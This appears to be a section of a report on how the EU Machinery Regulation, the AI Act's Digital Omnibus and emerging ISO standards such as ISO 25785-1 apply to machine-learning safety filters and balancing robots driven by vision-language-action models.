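According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, the strictest assessment procedures apply to six categories of product, and a third party rather than the manufacturer must assess whether these products conform. Two of the categories concern "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", one for separate components and one for systems built into a machine.

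The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and the definition matters for most of the filters described so far. A neural network whose weights stay fixed after sale doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense. But Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reads the term as covering behaviour learned in training as well as in use. That reading isn't legally binding, and such companies stand to gain from a broad one.

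If the broad reading is right, a latent safety filter that protects people needs third-party assessment, and so does a barrier filter that relies on a learned detector to protect them. A barrier with a hand-written formula and a conventional laser scanner involves no machine learning, so it would probably fall under other categories, such as logic units for safety functions.

The regulation also sets technical requirements, and several of them bear directly on safety filters:

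- A self-evolving machine that works with some autonomy must not act "beyond its defined task and movement space". A barrier function suits the second half of this rule well, since a movement space is a set of positions. The first half is harder for a VLA, whose selling point is that users can give it tasks nobody defined in advance.
- Software-based safety systems in such machines must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer has to keep the data for a year. A filter could record each proposed command, the correction and the value of h.
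- The machine and its operators must not be able to change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. This could restrict filters that accept new constraints from the user, particularly if the user can also remove one.
- If part of a protective device fails, the device has to stop the moving parts or prevent them from starting. KNOWS, which halts the arm when its program has no solution, comes closer to this principle than the multi-link shield.

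If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the regulation requires the design to come as close as possible.

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023, as adopted) say that a manufacturer's risk assessment should cover the software updates the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale. If an unforeseen change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and requires significant new protective measures, it counts as a substantial modification, and whoever makes it has to carry out a new conformity assessment. A company that plans to replace its VLA every few months would therefore have to cover those replacements in its initial risk assessment, although it can't yet know how the next model will behave.

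In July 2026, the European Union changed how these rules fit together with the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, removes machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as quality management, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

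*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The omnibus leaves the regulation's start date of 20 January 2027 unchanged. Machine-learning safety components may therefore face third-party assessment for about a year and a half before the detailed AI requirements apply.

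Some home robots may fall outside the regulation. It excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and it is unclear from its definitions whether a general-purpose robot that cooks and cleans counts as one. It also excludes machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories.

### Standards for robots that fall over

Cutting the power makes an arm on a table safer, but it makes a humanoid fall. Under the Machinery Regulation, a normal stop ends by cutting power to the motors. The regulation also allows an operational stop with the power on, if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. An emergency stop must not create additional risks. The regulation doesn't specify how a robot that needs power to stay upright should meet these requirements.

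BSI, the British standards body, pointed out in its notice for a new project that existing robot standards leave a gap here. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, does not apply to industrial sites, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots.

The new project is ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so it still has to pass a wider vote by national standards bodies. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That timeline would end around mid-2028, well after the Machinery Regulation starts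 to apply. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version that began in January 2026.

Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that restrict or prohibit public access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A planned second part will cover integrating the robots into particular applications. For homes, ISO refers manufacturers to other standards such as ISO 13482, so a company that wants to sell a humanoid with a VLA to families can't rely on ISO 25785-1.

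### What developers say about low-level safety

When Google DeepMind introduced the first Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, it wrote that its reasoning model could connect to low-level safety controllers specific to each robot. It mentioned collision avoidance, limits on contact force and stability as the classic safety measures. Under this arrangement, the foundation model evaluates whether a task is sensible, and the robot's controller handles physical safety. Neither this description nor the company's warning about its automatic stop near people specifies a barrier function.

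If customers run a model from the cloud, as they can with Physical Intelligence's models, a filter that protects people can't depend on the same connection as the model, because the Machinery Regulation requires that a lost connection not lead to a hazardous situation. Agarwal and Raghunathan ran both their policy and shield on a single laptop partly for this reason. The customer may also have the legal duty to comply, because the regulation treats a company that builds a machine for its own use as the manufacturer.

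The published tests of AEGIS, KNOWS, VLPSA and the multi-link shield took place in simulation or on research arms, so they don't show that any of these filters is used in a product. It is unclear whether any company sells a robot whose foundation model runs behind a barrier-function filter. Companies can use such filters without publishing their control software, so the lack of a public example doesn't show that none exists. Without a public example, though, outsiders have no failure rate from everyday use to compare with the laboratory results.
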